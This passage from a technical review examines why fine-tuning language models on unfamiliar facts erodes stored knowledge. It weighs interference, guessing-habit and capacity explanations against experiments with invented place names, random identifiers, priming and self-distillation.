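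The memory learns the new fact in both cases but loses Milan only in the first. The push is somewhat weaker for the identifier, but even a push of 0.69 would have changed Milan's scores by only 0.07.

Under this account, a new fact damages a stored fact about a similar subject only when the two have different answers. If Bergadena were in Italy, the same calculation would raise Milan's score for Italy from 1 to about 1.25.

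### How the damage adds up over many facts

In real training, each of thousands of new facts pushes Milan's scores. Kaplan and colleagues split the total push into random noise and a systematic pull towards the new answers. The pull stays bounded however many facts there are, and it fades as the model learns them, because *ū* then approaches *u*(*a*). The noise consists of pushes in many unrelated directions, which partly cancel but, like the steps of a random walk, still carry the scores further away as their number grows.

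The size of the noise depends on the accumulated overlap *Q*, which is the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and the keys of all *M* new subjects:

*Q* = *M* × (mean squared overlap).

Whether the noise makes the model lose the fact depends on the margin *m*, the lead of the correct answer over its closest competitor before fine-tuning. The resulting forgetting law is

probability of forgetting ≈ *F*(*m* / (*η* √(*Q*/*d*))),

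where *d* is the number of dimensions of the vectors and *F* is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, more overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger margin or more dimensions. More dimensions help because random vectors are closer to orthogonal in a larger space.

The table shows the results for a margin of 1, a learning rate of 1 and 1,600 dimensions, where *F* is the upper tail of a normal distribution. The numbers are only illustrative.

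| New facts | Overlap of each | Accumulated overlap *Q* | Noise | Probability of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| 40,000 | 0.1 | 400 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1,600 | 1 | 16% |
| 40,000 | 0.4 | 6,400 | 2 | 31% |

Because the law squares the overlap, making it four times as large has the same effect as training on 16 times as many facts.

The derivation relies on several idealisations:

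- The keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, although Kaplan and colleagues themselves measured how far representations of known subjects moved.
- Each new fact contributes one small step, and the steps do not influence each other.
- The answer vectors point in random directions.
- Every new fact has a different answer, and none of them is the answer to the stored fact. In their experiments, the answers were countries that occurred many times among both the new and the old facts.
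- The noise follows a normal distribution, which Kaplan and colleagues call a heuristic.

They also show that the law keeps its general form if several layers share the storage. Because of these simplifications, they use the law only to predict which of two conditions will cause more forgetting, not how much.

In one case, the law wrongly predicts which set of new facts does more damage. In the Qwen model before fine-tuning, the average cosine with real cities was 0.71 for invented names like Bergadena and 0.45 for random identifiers, which is far from zero. The accumulated overlap is therefore about 2.5 times as large for the names as for the same number of identifiers, and the law correctly predicts that the names do more damage. But a million identifiers would have about 40 times the accumulated overlap of 10,000 names. The law therefore predicts that the identifiers do more damage, whereas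 in Kaplan and colleagues' test with synthetic place names they did less.

The raw cosine may be the wrong measure of how much new facts disturb stored ones. Part of the 0.45 probably comes from a component that the representations of all subjects share. If the new answers are spread evenly over the countries, as they were in this test, their effects through this component largely cancel. Only the remaining similarity would then do lasting damage, and it could be close to zero for random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues did not separate the shared component from the remaining similarity.

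The prediction about margins has some support. After Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, while its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell by about 13. Two larger models lost 18–19 points on MaybeKnown facts and 11–12 on HighlyKnown ones. In Gekhman and colleagues' results for the natural mix, accuracy also fell more on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones.

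When Gekhman and colleagues trained on unknown facts alone, the HighlyKnown facts lost more accuracy than less well-known facts did, even though their large margins should have protected them. Either something besides accumulated noise contributed to that drop, or the HighlyKnown facts overlapped far more with the new ones, though nobody has measured that overlap.

The law does not cover WeaklyKnown facts, because the model never gives their answers as its first choice and so their margin is negative. Kaplan and colleagues found that training on HighlyKnown facts alone cut accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to under 5%. When the training data also included unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 14%. A model can therefore lose access to weakly stored facts without learning any new ones.

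### Old knowledge collapses before the model learns the new facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked almost step by step how learning new facts damages stored ones. They pre-trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace, employer and university. They then trained it on biographies of new people while repeatedly testing it on the old ones. All training and testing used the same kind of sentence, so the model had no new answer format to learn.

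The model's performance on the people it had learned about earlier collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. With longer training, the model learned the new facts.

Zucchet and colleagues compared the model's loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the loss of a model that predicts each answer according to how common it is, regardless of the person. For birthplaces, which they drew at random from 800 cities, this baseline is ln 800 ≈ 6.7. The loss on people the model had learned about earlier rose almost to the baseline, but the model still answered some questions about them correctly, so the rise in loss overstates how much it forgot.

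Further training alone did not cause the collapse. In a separate run, Zucchet and colleagues pre-trained a model on facts about 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model then knew about half of the facts about the 120,000 rarer people. Fine-tuning on some of these rarer people caused no fast collapse, and accuracy on all 120,000 rose to nearly 70%.

At first sight, this timing is a problem for the interference account. If storing new facts does the damage, the damage should grow as the model stores them. It did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment and in Kaplan and colleagues' version of it, but in this experiment most of the damage came before the model stored the new facts.

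The formula for a single update offers a possible explanation, because the damage depends on how hard training pushes, and the push is strongest before the model has learned anything. The pre-trained model gave confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people, with a loss above the no-knowledge baseline. In the formula, *ū* is then far from the target answer, so every new person contributes a strong push. These pushes can overturn old facts with small margins long before the model has learned any single new fact.

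The model learns what the new facts have in common faster than it learns each fact, because every new fact reinforces the shared pattern, while learning a single fact requires connecting one particular name to one particular answer. Palit and colleagues point out that learning the shared pattern also affects every old fact, through the part that all keys share. In their experiments, this made recall of the old facts collapse suddenly only when the new answers came from a limited part of the range of possible answers. When the new answers came from the full range, as in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, recall declined slowly.

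So the common push in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment may instead have been towards Kang and colleagues' default guess, which here means answering according to how common each city or employer is. When the model has a large loss on people it knows nothing about, the quickest way to reduce it is to replace confident guesses with this default. If the model starts answering the same way about people it learned about earlier, its loss on them will rise towards the no-knowledge baseline, as it did. Zucchet and colleagues likewise suggest that the old knowledge degrades while the model is correcting its overconfidence. On this reading, the early collapse supports the disposition account at least as well as the interference account.

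The two explanations can also be hard to separate in principle, because overlapping keys are one way for a general habit of guessing to spread from new names to old ones. Zucchet and colleagues favor damage to the stored associations, since attention barely changed and a small network without attention reproduced the collapse. The keys in that network were random vectors, so subjects can interfere without having similar meanings if the memory is crowded enough.

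The reason the damage came late in the other experiments is less clear. Kaplan and colleagues' models were learning the question format during the first two epochs, and the accuracy they gained from this could have hidden an early loss. A few hundred steps are also less than half an epoch in their setup, so the tests could have missed a brief drop. Neither possibility explains why accuracy kept falling afterwards, as the models learned the unknown facts. The interference account is strongest at explaining this later decline.

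### Why replay does not prevent the initial drop

Zucchet and colleagues also tried replay, mixing biographies of people the model had already learned about into the new training data. Replay helped the model recover and reduced how much old knowledge it had lost in the end, but it did not prevent the initial drop.

Image classifiers that learn several tasks in sequence show the same pattern, which *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) named the stability gap. In one of the paper's tests with replay, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to an average low of 0.5%, while average accuracy over all tasks was 32.9% at the end of training. Researchers who tested their models only after each task had missed the drop.

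Their explanation is that replayed examples have almost no effect at first, because the model already gets them right. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to an old question a probability of 0.99 and the target answer to a new question a probability of 0.001. The errors are 0.01 and 0.999, so the new example has about 100 times the effect. The old example counteracts this only once the model has started to get it wrong. Replay therefore works at least partly by making the model relearn what it has just lost.

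*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe drop even when training continues on all the old data alongside the new. *Chunking* (2023) found sudden drops when the new data came from the same distribution as the old, as it did for Zucchet and colleagues' new people. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that other researchers have seen a similar drop when they continued pre-training large language models.

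These studies support the idea that large early errors cause much of the damage, but they do not show that new facts most disturb stored facts about similar subjects. De Lange and colleagues even found a larger drop in accuracy between less similar tasks. Their classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits at one angle and then at others. When each task rotated the digits by another 10 degrees, accuracy on earlier tasks never fell below 94.3% on average, but with rotations of 80 degrees it fell to 69.2%. This is compatible with the associative memory, because rotating a digit does not change the correct answer, and overlap helps when similar inputs have the same answer.

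### New answers leak into other contexts

The formula also predicts that the model will start giving new answers where they do not belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured this effect, which they call priming. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" or "ramen". The texts range from true statements to fantasy and scrambled words.

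In each run, a single text replaced one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 batches of a language model's training. One text about hurricanes, for instance, says that people associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin.

The priming score is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over test prompts on the same theme. A high score does not always mean a wrong answer. If the probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100 and the model's first choice stays the same. But Sun and colleagues also sampled answers and found that the keyword appeared more often after training. In many cases it replaced an answer the model had previously given with high certainty.

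Of the eight text properties compared, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in the text before training on it. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce the pattern, even with 20 batches between them.

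This result concerns the answer part of the formula, which is larger when the model gives the target a low probability. But if the answer vectors are orthogonal, the push towards the target in a single step is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the target's current probability. This is 0.9 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.99999 when *p* is 0.00001, so the first step should leak almost equally in both cases.

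The difference becomes large over many steps, because the model needs many more steps to learn an unlikely keyword. To raise the keyword's probability from *p* to one half, training must increase its score relative to the alternatives by ln((1 − *p*)/*p*). This increase is 2.2 for a starting probability of 0.1 and 11.5 for 0.00001. Suppose that half of the increase carries over to a related prompt in which the keyword is very unlikely. The keyword's probability there triples if the starting probability on the trained prompt was 0.1, and grows about 300-fold if it was 0.00001.

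If this explanation is right, priming should increase as the model learns the text itself. Sun and colleagues checked this over the first five training steps. Priming and learning increased together in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, although all three models showed the overall pattern. They conclude that they do not know the mechanism. The associative memory explanation is therefore plausible for PaLM-2 but incomplete for Llama and Gemma.

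Sun and colleagues ran a more direct test, which changed the keyword's probability but kept the text's content. They had the 48 texts that caused the most priming rewritten with intermediate steps that made the keyword much less surprising. For example, the claim that a ripe banana is vermilion became a statement that the banana is bright red-orange instead of yellow, or more accurately vermilion. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and PaLM-2 still learned the original text. Rewording the texts without these steps reduced priming less.

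Sun and colleagues found an even stronger remedy by accident. After training, they undid the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. In PaLM-2, this reduced priming by a median of 96% and left the memory of the text largely intact. The formula does not obviously explain this, because the same update teaches the new fact and causes the leakage. The largest changes might lie along directions that many related prompts share, but the researchers did not test this.

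The leakage also had limits that resemble those of key overlap. A text about a color strongly affected prompts about other colors, but only weakly affected prompts about jobs or countries. However, joy, sand and polluted water are not similar subjects. The training text and the test prompts both concern color, so the leakage could pass through the relation instead of the subject, as in Ghosal and colleagues' account, with "vermilion" becoming a generic answer to questions about color. Sun and colleagues varied how surprising the new answer was, but not how much its subject resembled the subjects of the test prompts.

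## An experiment that varies similarity of names and number of facts separately

If the interference account is right, a new fact should cause more hallucination when its subject resembles subjects the model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented places, independently varying how closely the names resembled real ones and how many new facts the model learned. No other experiment compares the explanations as directly, but the results are more compatible with the disposition account than Kaplan and colleagues suggest.

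### Reproducing the damage

Kaplan and colleagues first repeated the original experiment with only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. They used four relations from EntityQuestions: the country of a place, the capital of a country, the language of a work and the country of origin of a work. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B either on 8,000 facts from each category or on the 8,000 HighlyKnown facts alone. The table shows the model's accuracy at the end of training.

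| Training data | Known training facts | Unknown training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known only | 99.9% | – | 95.8% |

Accuracy fell 15 points from its peak of 93% while the model was learning the unknown facts, then levelled off once it had learned them.

The timing links the damage to learning new facts, but it doesn't favor any one explanation. The model could lose old facts at this stage because it is learning to guess, because the new facts interfere with similar old ones, or because it is running out of capacity to store facts.

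### Invented towns and random identifiers

To separate these possibilities, Kaplan and colleagues used a single question, "Which country is X located in?", and changed only the name. They split all the real place names in their data into tokens and recombined first, middle and last tokens into new names such as Bergadena, discarding any that matched a real place. As an alternative to these names, they used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each invented place a real country at random, using every country about equally often.

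The model trained on between a thousand and a million of these facts. In every run, it learned all of them and still answered at least 90% of the known training facts correctly. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like names, but with identifiers it never fell by more than 4 points at any number of facts.

The form of the answers made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the million-fact runs with invented country names and with random country labels as answers. Scores fell by 38 to 41 points for name-like places with both kinds of answer, and by about 4 points for identifiers.

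They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like name with tokens from identifiers. For each kind, they measured the average cosine similarity to real cities in the model's last layer before any fine-tuning. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise cities from the same model's representations, and it gave real cities an average probability of 0.91.

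| Invented names | Cosine with real cities | Classifier's probability of "city" | Points lost after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The damage rises with both measures. The order of the cosines is reliable, since it held at every layer after the earliest ones and in two repeat runs. The order of the classifier's probabilities appeared in only one of the repeats.

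Kaplan and colleagues call this semantic overlap, but the realistic invented names also share spelling with the real ones. A token such as "Berg" comes from a real place name and recurs in many of the million invented names, each time with a randomly chosen country. Training may therefore disturb what the model associates with the token, even if Bergadena and Bergamo have nothing else in common. Replacing tokens with pieces of identifiers reduces both kinds of similarity at once, so testing the intermediate names cannot separate their effects.

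The two kinds of name may also lead to weight updates of different sizes. Bergadena sounds like it comes from a particular country, so the model may start with a confident wrong answer and receive larger updates, while an identifier suggests no particular country. Zucchet and colleagues linked early damage to confident errors of this kind. Kaplan and colleagues do not report the model's initial loss on the two kinds of name, so part of the difference could come from the size of the updates instead of the overlap.

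### How much room a million facts need

On the capacity account, new facts displace old ones because the model lacks room for both. If so, the damage should depend on how much new information the model stores and hardly at all on how similar the names are.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) give the best-known estimate of the limit in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on synthetic facts and calculated the fewest bits that could encode what each model had learned. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data and measured a higher limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

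At the estimated 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store 3 billion bits. Storing one of 200 countries takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so a million country labels take 7.6 million bits, or about 0.25% of the model's capacity. Kaplan and colleagues do not make this calculation.

Allen-Zhu and Li also count the bits needed to specify which names exist. For *N* names out of *N*₀ possible ones, this is about *N* log₂(*N*₀/*N*). An identifier has eight characters with 16 options each, which gives about 4.3 billion possibilities and adds 12 bits per fact. The total is then about 20 million bits:

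| Assumed capacity | Total for 1.5 billion parameters | Share needed for labels | Share needed for labels and identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per parameter | 1.5 billion bits | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 2 bits per parameter | 3 billion bits | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 5.4 billion bits | 0.14% | 0.4% |

The new facts alone are far below the limit, but pre-training may already have used most of the model's capacity. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the Qwen 2.5 pre-training data contain 18 trillion tokens. If the 1.5B model was trained on all of them, that is 12,000 tokens per parameter.

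*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a ratio can matter. The researchers pre-trained a model with 6 million parameters on mixed English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned it on Spanish with a penalty for changing its earlier predictions. After 20 tokens per parameter of pre-training, the model could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but after 17,000, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse.

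But even a full model should lose few of its stored facts when it learns a million country labels. If each new bit displaces one old bit and the losses are spread evenly, 20 million new bits displace 0.7% of the 3 billion stored bits. Losing 40% of the stored facts this way would require displacing 1.2 billion bits, about 60 times as many as the new facts need.

A shortage of capacity across the whole model therefore cannot explain the 39 points. The small loss with identifiers is weaker evidence against the capacity explanation than it looks, because that explanation predicts a loss of less than one point when the model learns so little information. Capacity could still matter when a small, heavily trained model has to learn a whole new language or field.

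Capacity could also run out locally, if place names occupy a small part of the model's representation space that fills up long before the whole network does. This is hard to distinguish from interference, since facts in an associative memory crowd each other because their keys overlap.

### Learning to guess only about identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues also treat the result as evidence against the disposition account. The model had to answer questions about unknown places in both conditions, so a general habit of answering without knowledge should have caused similar damage in both.

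This argument counts against a habit of guessing on every question, but not against a habit that depends on the subject. Every identifier is "Loc_" followed by a string that is not the name of any real city. A model could learn to guess when a question contains such a string and still use its stored facts for Milan. Bergadena is harder to distinguish from real towns, so a habit of guessing about places like it would spread to some of them. The intermediate names also fit this explanation, because each identifier token makes an invented place easier to tell from a real one.

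Models can use markers in this way. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk text, the amount of useful knowledge the models could store fell 20-fold. It fell only twofold when they put a special token in front of every useful text, because the models learned from the token which text to treat as useful. The experiment involved pre-training and measured storage, not guessing, but it makes a habit limited to "Loc_" names plausible. Kang and colleagues' models likewise gave their default guess mainly to unfamiliar questions.

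The damage that remained at the end of training is harder to explain with the disposition account. By then, the model answered every question about the invented places correctly, whereas guessing among 200 countries would be right about once in 200 times, so training no longer rewarded guessing. The account would have to add that the model picked up the habit of guessing early and kept it for real towns after guessing stopped helping with the invented ones.

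The damage also grew with the number of name-like facts, although a model should need only a few thousand examples to learn a general habit of guessing. But the share of unknown facts in the training data presumably grew too, which could strengthen that habit.

The result also fits poorly with Ghosal and colleagues' explanation, in which training on little-known subjects shifts attention from the subject to the wording of the question. The wording was the same for both kinds of name, and the model knew nothing about either, so a shift that affected all questions with this wording should have harmed answers about real cities in both conditions. However, the countries were about equally common, so the model would have gained little by ignoring the name, and the experiment may not have caused such a shift.

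The mix of known and unknown facts was the same for both kinds of name, so it also cannot explain a tenfold difference in damage by itself.

### The forgetting law and a million identifiers

With raw cosines, the forgetting law wrongly predicts more damage from a million identifiers than from 10,000 name-like names. The identifiers have about 40 times the accumulated overlap (the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with a stored one), but they cause a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. A component common to all representations could explain this. Kaplan and colleagues report raw cosines in the paper's appendices and do not mention subtracting such a component, so the appendices don't show whether it does.

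The common component can be large. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) notes that two random internal states from the same layer of a language model often have a cosine above 0.5, because all states share a direction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that in the last layer of GPT-2, the average representations of different tokens lie at a distance from their common centre of about 0.3 times the centre's length. Two tokens with nothing else in common would then have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.92. The identifiers' cosine of 0.45 with cities could therefore come entirely from the common component.

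Palit and colleagues provide a way to separate the two parts. In their model, a share *α* of every key is common to all subjects, and the overlap of two keys is roughly

overlap = *α* + (1 − *α*) × *r*,

where *r* is the similarity of the parts specific to each subject. Because the pushes through the common part largely cancel when the new answers are evenly spread, as the countries were, the law should use *r* instead of the raw cosine.

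If the identifiers' whole cosine of 0.45 is the common part, name-like names have *r* = (0.71 − 0.45)/0.55 ≈ 0.47. The identifiers' specific parts would then be unrelated to those of cities, but they would still overlap slightly by chance. The model's vectors have 1,536 dimensions, so the mean squared overlap of two random ones is 1/1,536. The table compares the two ways of calculating the accumulated overlap.

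| New facts | Accumulated overlap, raw cosines | Accumulated overlap, common part removed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 identifiers | 2,025 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 names, two tokens replaced | 3,364 | 559 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 identifiers | 202,500 | 651 | about 4 |
| 10,000 names, one token replaced | 4,096 | 1,193 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 name-like names | 5,041 | 2,235 | 10.3 |
| 1,000,000 name-like names | 504,100 | 223,500 | 39 |

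The law predicts the correct order of all six conditions once the common component is removed. A common component is therefore a good candidate for the missing explanation, but nobody has measured it in this model. The calculation assumes that all of the identifiers' overlap comes from this component. It also squares the average cosines, whereas the law uses the average of the squared cosines.

Another result from Kaplan and colleagues seems to contradict this explanation. They gave identifiers random country labels as answers, so the new answers came from a part of the vocabulary that the old facts never use. The pushes through the common part should then have added up and harmed every city, but the loss was only about 4 points. However, Palit and colleagues found that this kind of damage can reverse once a model has learned its new facts. Kaplan and colleagues' models had learned all of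 theirs, so a temporary loss would not appear in the final scores.

### When similarity does not predict the loss

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the overlap between identifiers and natural names is the same in both directions. If that overlap is small, a model that has learned facts about random strings should retain them after training on ordinary facts, but in the two-stage experiment by Chen and colleagues it did not.

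In the first stage, Llama 3 8B memorised key-value pairs made of random eight-character strings. It still recalled 17.4% of them after training on EntityQuestions and 2.1% after training on LAMA, another set of facts about real entities. After training on more random pairs it recalled only 0.5%, as one would expect from overlap, but the large losses after training on facts about real entities are surprising. Unfamiliar facts from TriviaQA were retained better, at 40.5% after EntityQuestions and 4.3% after LAMA.

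This result shows that low overlap alone does not protect a fact. The forgetting law can explain the result if newly memorised strings have small margins, so that a weak disturbance can overturn them. The new answers may also have contributed, because they were all words and names, and training on them pushed the model away from random strings in general.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 4B one invented fact, followed by ten others in a fixed order. When they trained each later fact by repeating the same statement, the model answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact correctly. When they used 24 varied examples for each later fact, it answered 44–48% correctly. Both kinds of run taught the same facts about the same subjects, so the similarity of the subjects cannot explain the difference in forgetting.

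They also tried to reduce interference directly, by penalising each update to the weights for overlapping with earlier ones. This cut the measured overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029 but did not clearly improve retention, which was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. This is a weak test of the interference account, because the overlap was close to zero from the start and the penalty applied to changes in the attention layers instead of the subjects' keys. The effect of varied examples is a stronger reason to think that overlap between subjects is only one of the causes.

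### Movement of the stored representations

Kaplan and colleagues also looked for signs of interference inside the model. They took the representation of each held-out subject at the last token of its name, in layer 14 of 28, and measured drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the representations before and during training.

In the runs with 10,000 new facts, drift rose to about 5% within the first epoch, while the model was learning the question format. It stayed there when the subjects had identifiers, but continued to about 11% when they had name-like names. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the extra 6 percentage points to interference between similar subjects.

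Drift and damage occur together, but this doesn't show that drift causes the damage. The associative memory behind the forgetting law has fixed keys, so it doesn't predict drift.

Kaplan and colleagues also checked whether the vectors for the held-out subjects all shifted together or moved relative to one another. The cosines between pairs of them changed by about 0.07 on average, which they interpret as rearrangement. However, adding the same vector to all of them also changes their cosines. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (1, 1) to both raises it to 0.8. The change in cosines therefore does not rule out a common shift of the kind Palit and colleagues describe.

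Another measurement fits both main explanations. During training, the representations of real and invented places moved apart, with their average cosine similarity falling by about 0.09. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the new places formed their own cluster and displaced their neighbours. But a model learning to treat real and invented places differently would show the same change.

### Learning new facts while staying close to an earlier model

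If learning new facts did damage only by disturbing old answers, a method that holds those answers in place should prevent it. Kaplan and colleagues used *self-distillation*, which trains a model to imitate an earlier version of itself. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy as the teacher. They then continued training on known and unknown facts with the loss

*L* = *L*(target answers) + *λ* · *L*(difference from the teacher),

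where the second term grows as the model's probabilities for the next token move away from the teacher's. It uses the same training questions, so it needs no data about the held-out facts.

They compared it with methods that restrict changes to the weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and a distance penalty keeps them close to an earlier copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) more strongly protects weights that matter for known facts. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The table shows the best version of each method on the original 16,000 facts.

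| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Distance penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost all the new facts. A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

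In the test with 10,000 name-like places, self-distillation kept drift near 5%, while the distance penalty left the loss at about 10 points. Kaplan and colleagues also tried applying the teacher's constraint to only 76 tokens at each position. The loss was about 3 points with the 76 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability, and about 10 points with 76 random tokens. Old facts are therefore protected by keeping the balance between plausible answers, not by limiting changes to the weights in general.

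This fits the interference account, in which the damage consists of changes in the scores of competing answers. But self-distillation also changes how far training raises the scores of the new answers. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the teacher gives the old, wrong one a probability of 0.99. With Kaplan and colleagues' settings, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives the new answer a probability of about 0.63. The model then answers correctly, but the new answer's score relative to the old one has to rise by only about 5.1, compared with 9.2 to reach a probability of 0.99. Any account in which harder training does more damage would therefore also predict that self-distillation helps.

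The disposition account can also explain the result. The teacher has trained only on known facts, so its training has not rewarded answering without knowledge. A model that has to stay close to the teacher will tend to keep using what it knows.

### A check on ordinary instruction data

Finally, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. They tested it on 229 facts that, before this training, it had known well. Another language model compared its responses with reference answers.

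| Model | Held-out known facts | Responses preferred over the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |

With standard SFT, accuracy on the known facts first rose to 86.9% and then fell by 7.4 points, or 17 of the 229 questions. The model ended with only about six fewer correct answers than before fine-tuning. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 1.7 points below the same peak. The 1.8-point difference in preferred responses is within the variation Kaplan and colleagues saw when they evaluated the same base model repeatedly.

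The check shows that self-distillation can help on realistic data, where the damage is smaller than in the controlled experiments. It does not test the role of similarity, because nobody measured how closely the new facts in Alpaca resemble the 229 old ones.

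## Attention or stored associations as the place of the damage

A model can lose a known answer if training damages either the stored associations, which are mostly in the feed-forward layers, or the attention that carries the retrieved information to the position of the answer.

The strong reading of the disposition account and Ghosal and colleagues' theory both suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to ignore the subject. If so, attention to the subject's name should fall and the stored associations should survive. If new facts instead interfere with old ones, the associations themselves should change.

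Ghosal and colleagues' one-layer model multiplies each token's support for an answer by the attention on that token, so damage to either the attention or the stored associations can make the generic answer win. The generic answer's support is again 3.

| State of the model | Attention on the subject | Subject's support for the correct answer | Score of the correct answer | Score of the generic answer |
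|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.7 | 6 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Attention has shifted | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Association has weakened | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The model gives the generic answer in both lower rows, but setting attention back to 0.7 would correct the answer only in the first.

### Attention to the name falls along with accuracy

Dang and colleagues measured the model's attention to the tokens of a person's name when it generates the first token of a fact about that person. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, this attention peaks in layers 12 to 24, so they averaged over those layers. They report the average as a change relative to a baseline model fine-tuned only on known facts.

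As the share of unknown facts of one type rose from 5% to 100%, attention to the name gradually fell, and so did accuracy. Both fell faster when the remaining known facts of that type were removed. The same pattern appeared with real facts from EntityQuestions. Adding known facts late in training raised attention to the name again.

To test whether the fall in attention causes the errors, the researchers added a loss term that penalized changes in the output of every attention layer. With the penalty, the model lost much less accuracy on the type of fact that included unknown examples and on the real-world questions. It also had more time to learn the new facts, since training continued until accuracy on the training data passed 95% or ten epochs ended. A quarter of the training facts were unknown, so a model had to learn at least four fifths of the unknown facts to pass 95%.

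There are two problems with treating this as good evidence that attention is to blame. The first is that on the real-world questions, accuracy improved with the penalty even though attention to the name fell further than it did without the penalty. If low attention to the name were the main cause of the errors, accuracy should have got worse.

Dang and colleagues attribute the lower attention to the penalty, which prevents the increase in attention to names that training on known facts normally produces. When they applied the penalty to the baseline model, its attention to names was 9.21% lower and its accuracy 3.67% lower than after normal training. But their explanation doesn't show why accuracy on the real-world questions improved.

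The second problem is that the penalty applies to the outputs of the attention layers, which depend on more than where the model attends. An attention layer computes weights over the earlier positions and then takes a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. Earlier feed-forward layers helped produce these vectors, so keeping the output constant also protects some of what those layers have stored.

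Their experiment on wording is better evidence that the damage lies outside the stored facts. After training on one reasoning task about unknown people, accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. Both kinds of question require the same birth year, death year, major or university. Damage to the stored associations should have lowered accuracy about equally on both, whereas the effect of a shift in attention could depend on the words around the name.

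### Stable attention and a network without any

Zucchet and colleagues considered the same explanation for the sudden collapse in their small transformer, and mostly rejected it. They fine-tuned the model on 4,000 new people and tracked several properties of its attention:

- how much the last token of a name attends to the rest of the name, which lets the model combine first, middle and last names into one person;
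- how much attention goes to the name, and how much to the surrounding text, when the model predicts the first token of an attribute;
- how sharply attention concentrates on a few tokens.

All of these attention measurements changed very little while the model's recall of the old people collapsed. The results were similar on biographies of the old people and the new ones.

They acknowledge that this analysis is correlational and leaves out the content that attention moves. Averaging over all the heads in a layer could also hide a change in the few heads that matter most for recall.

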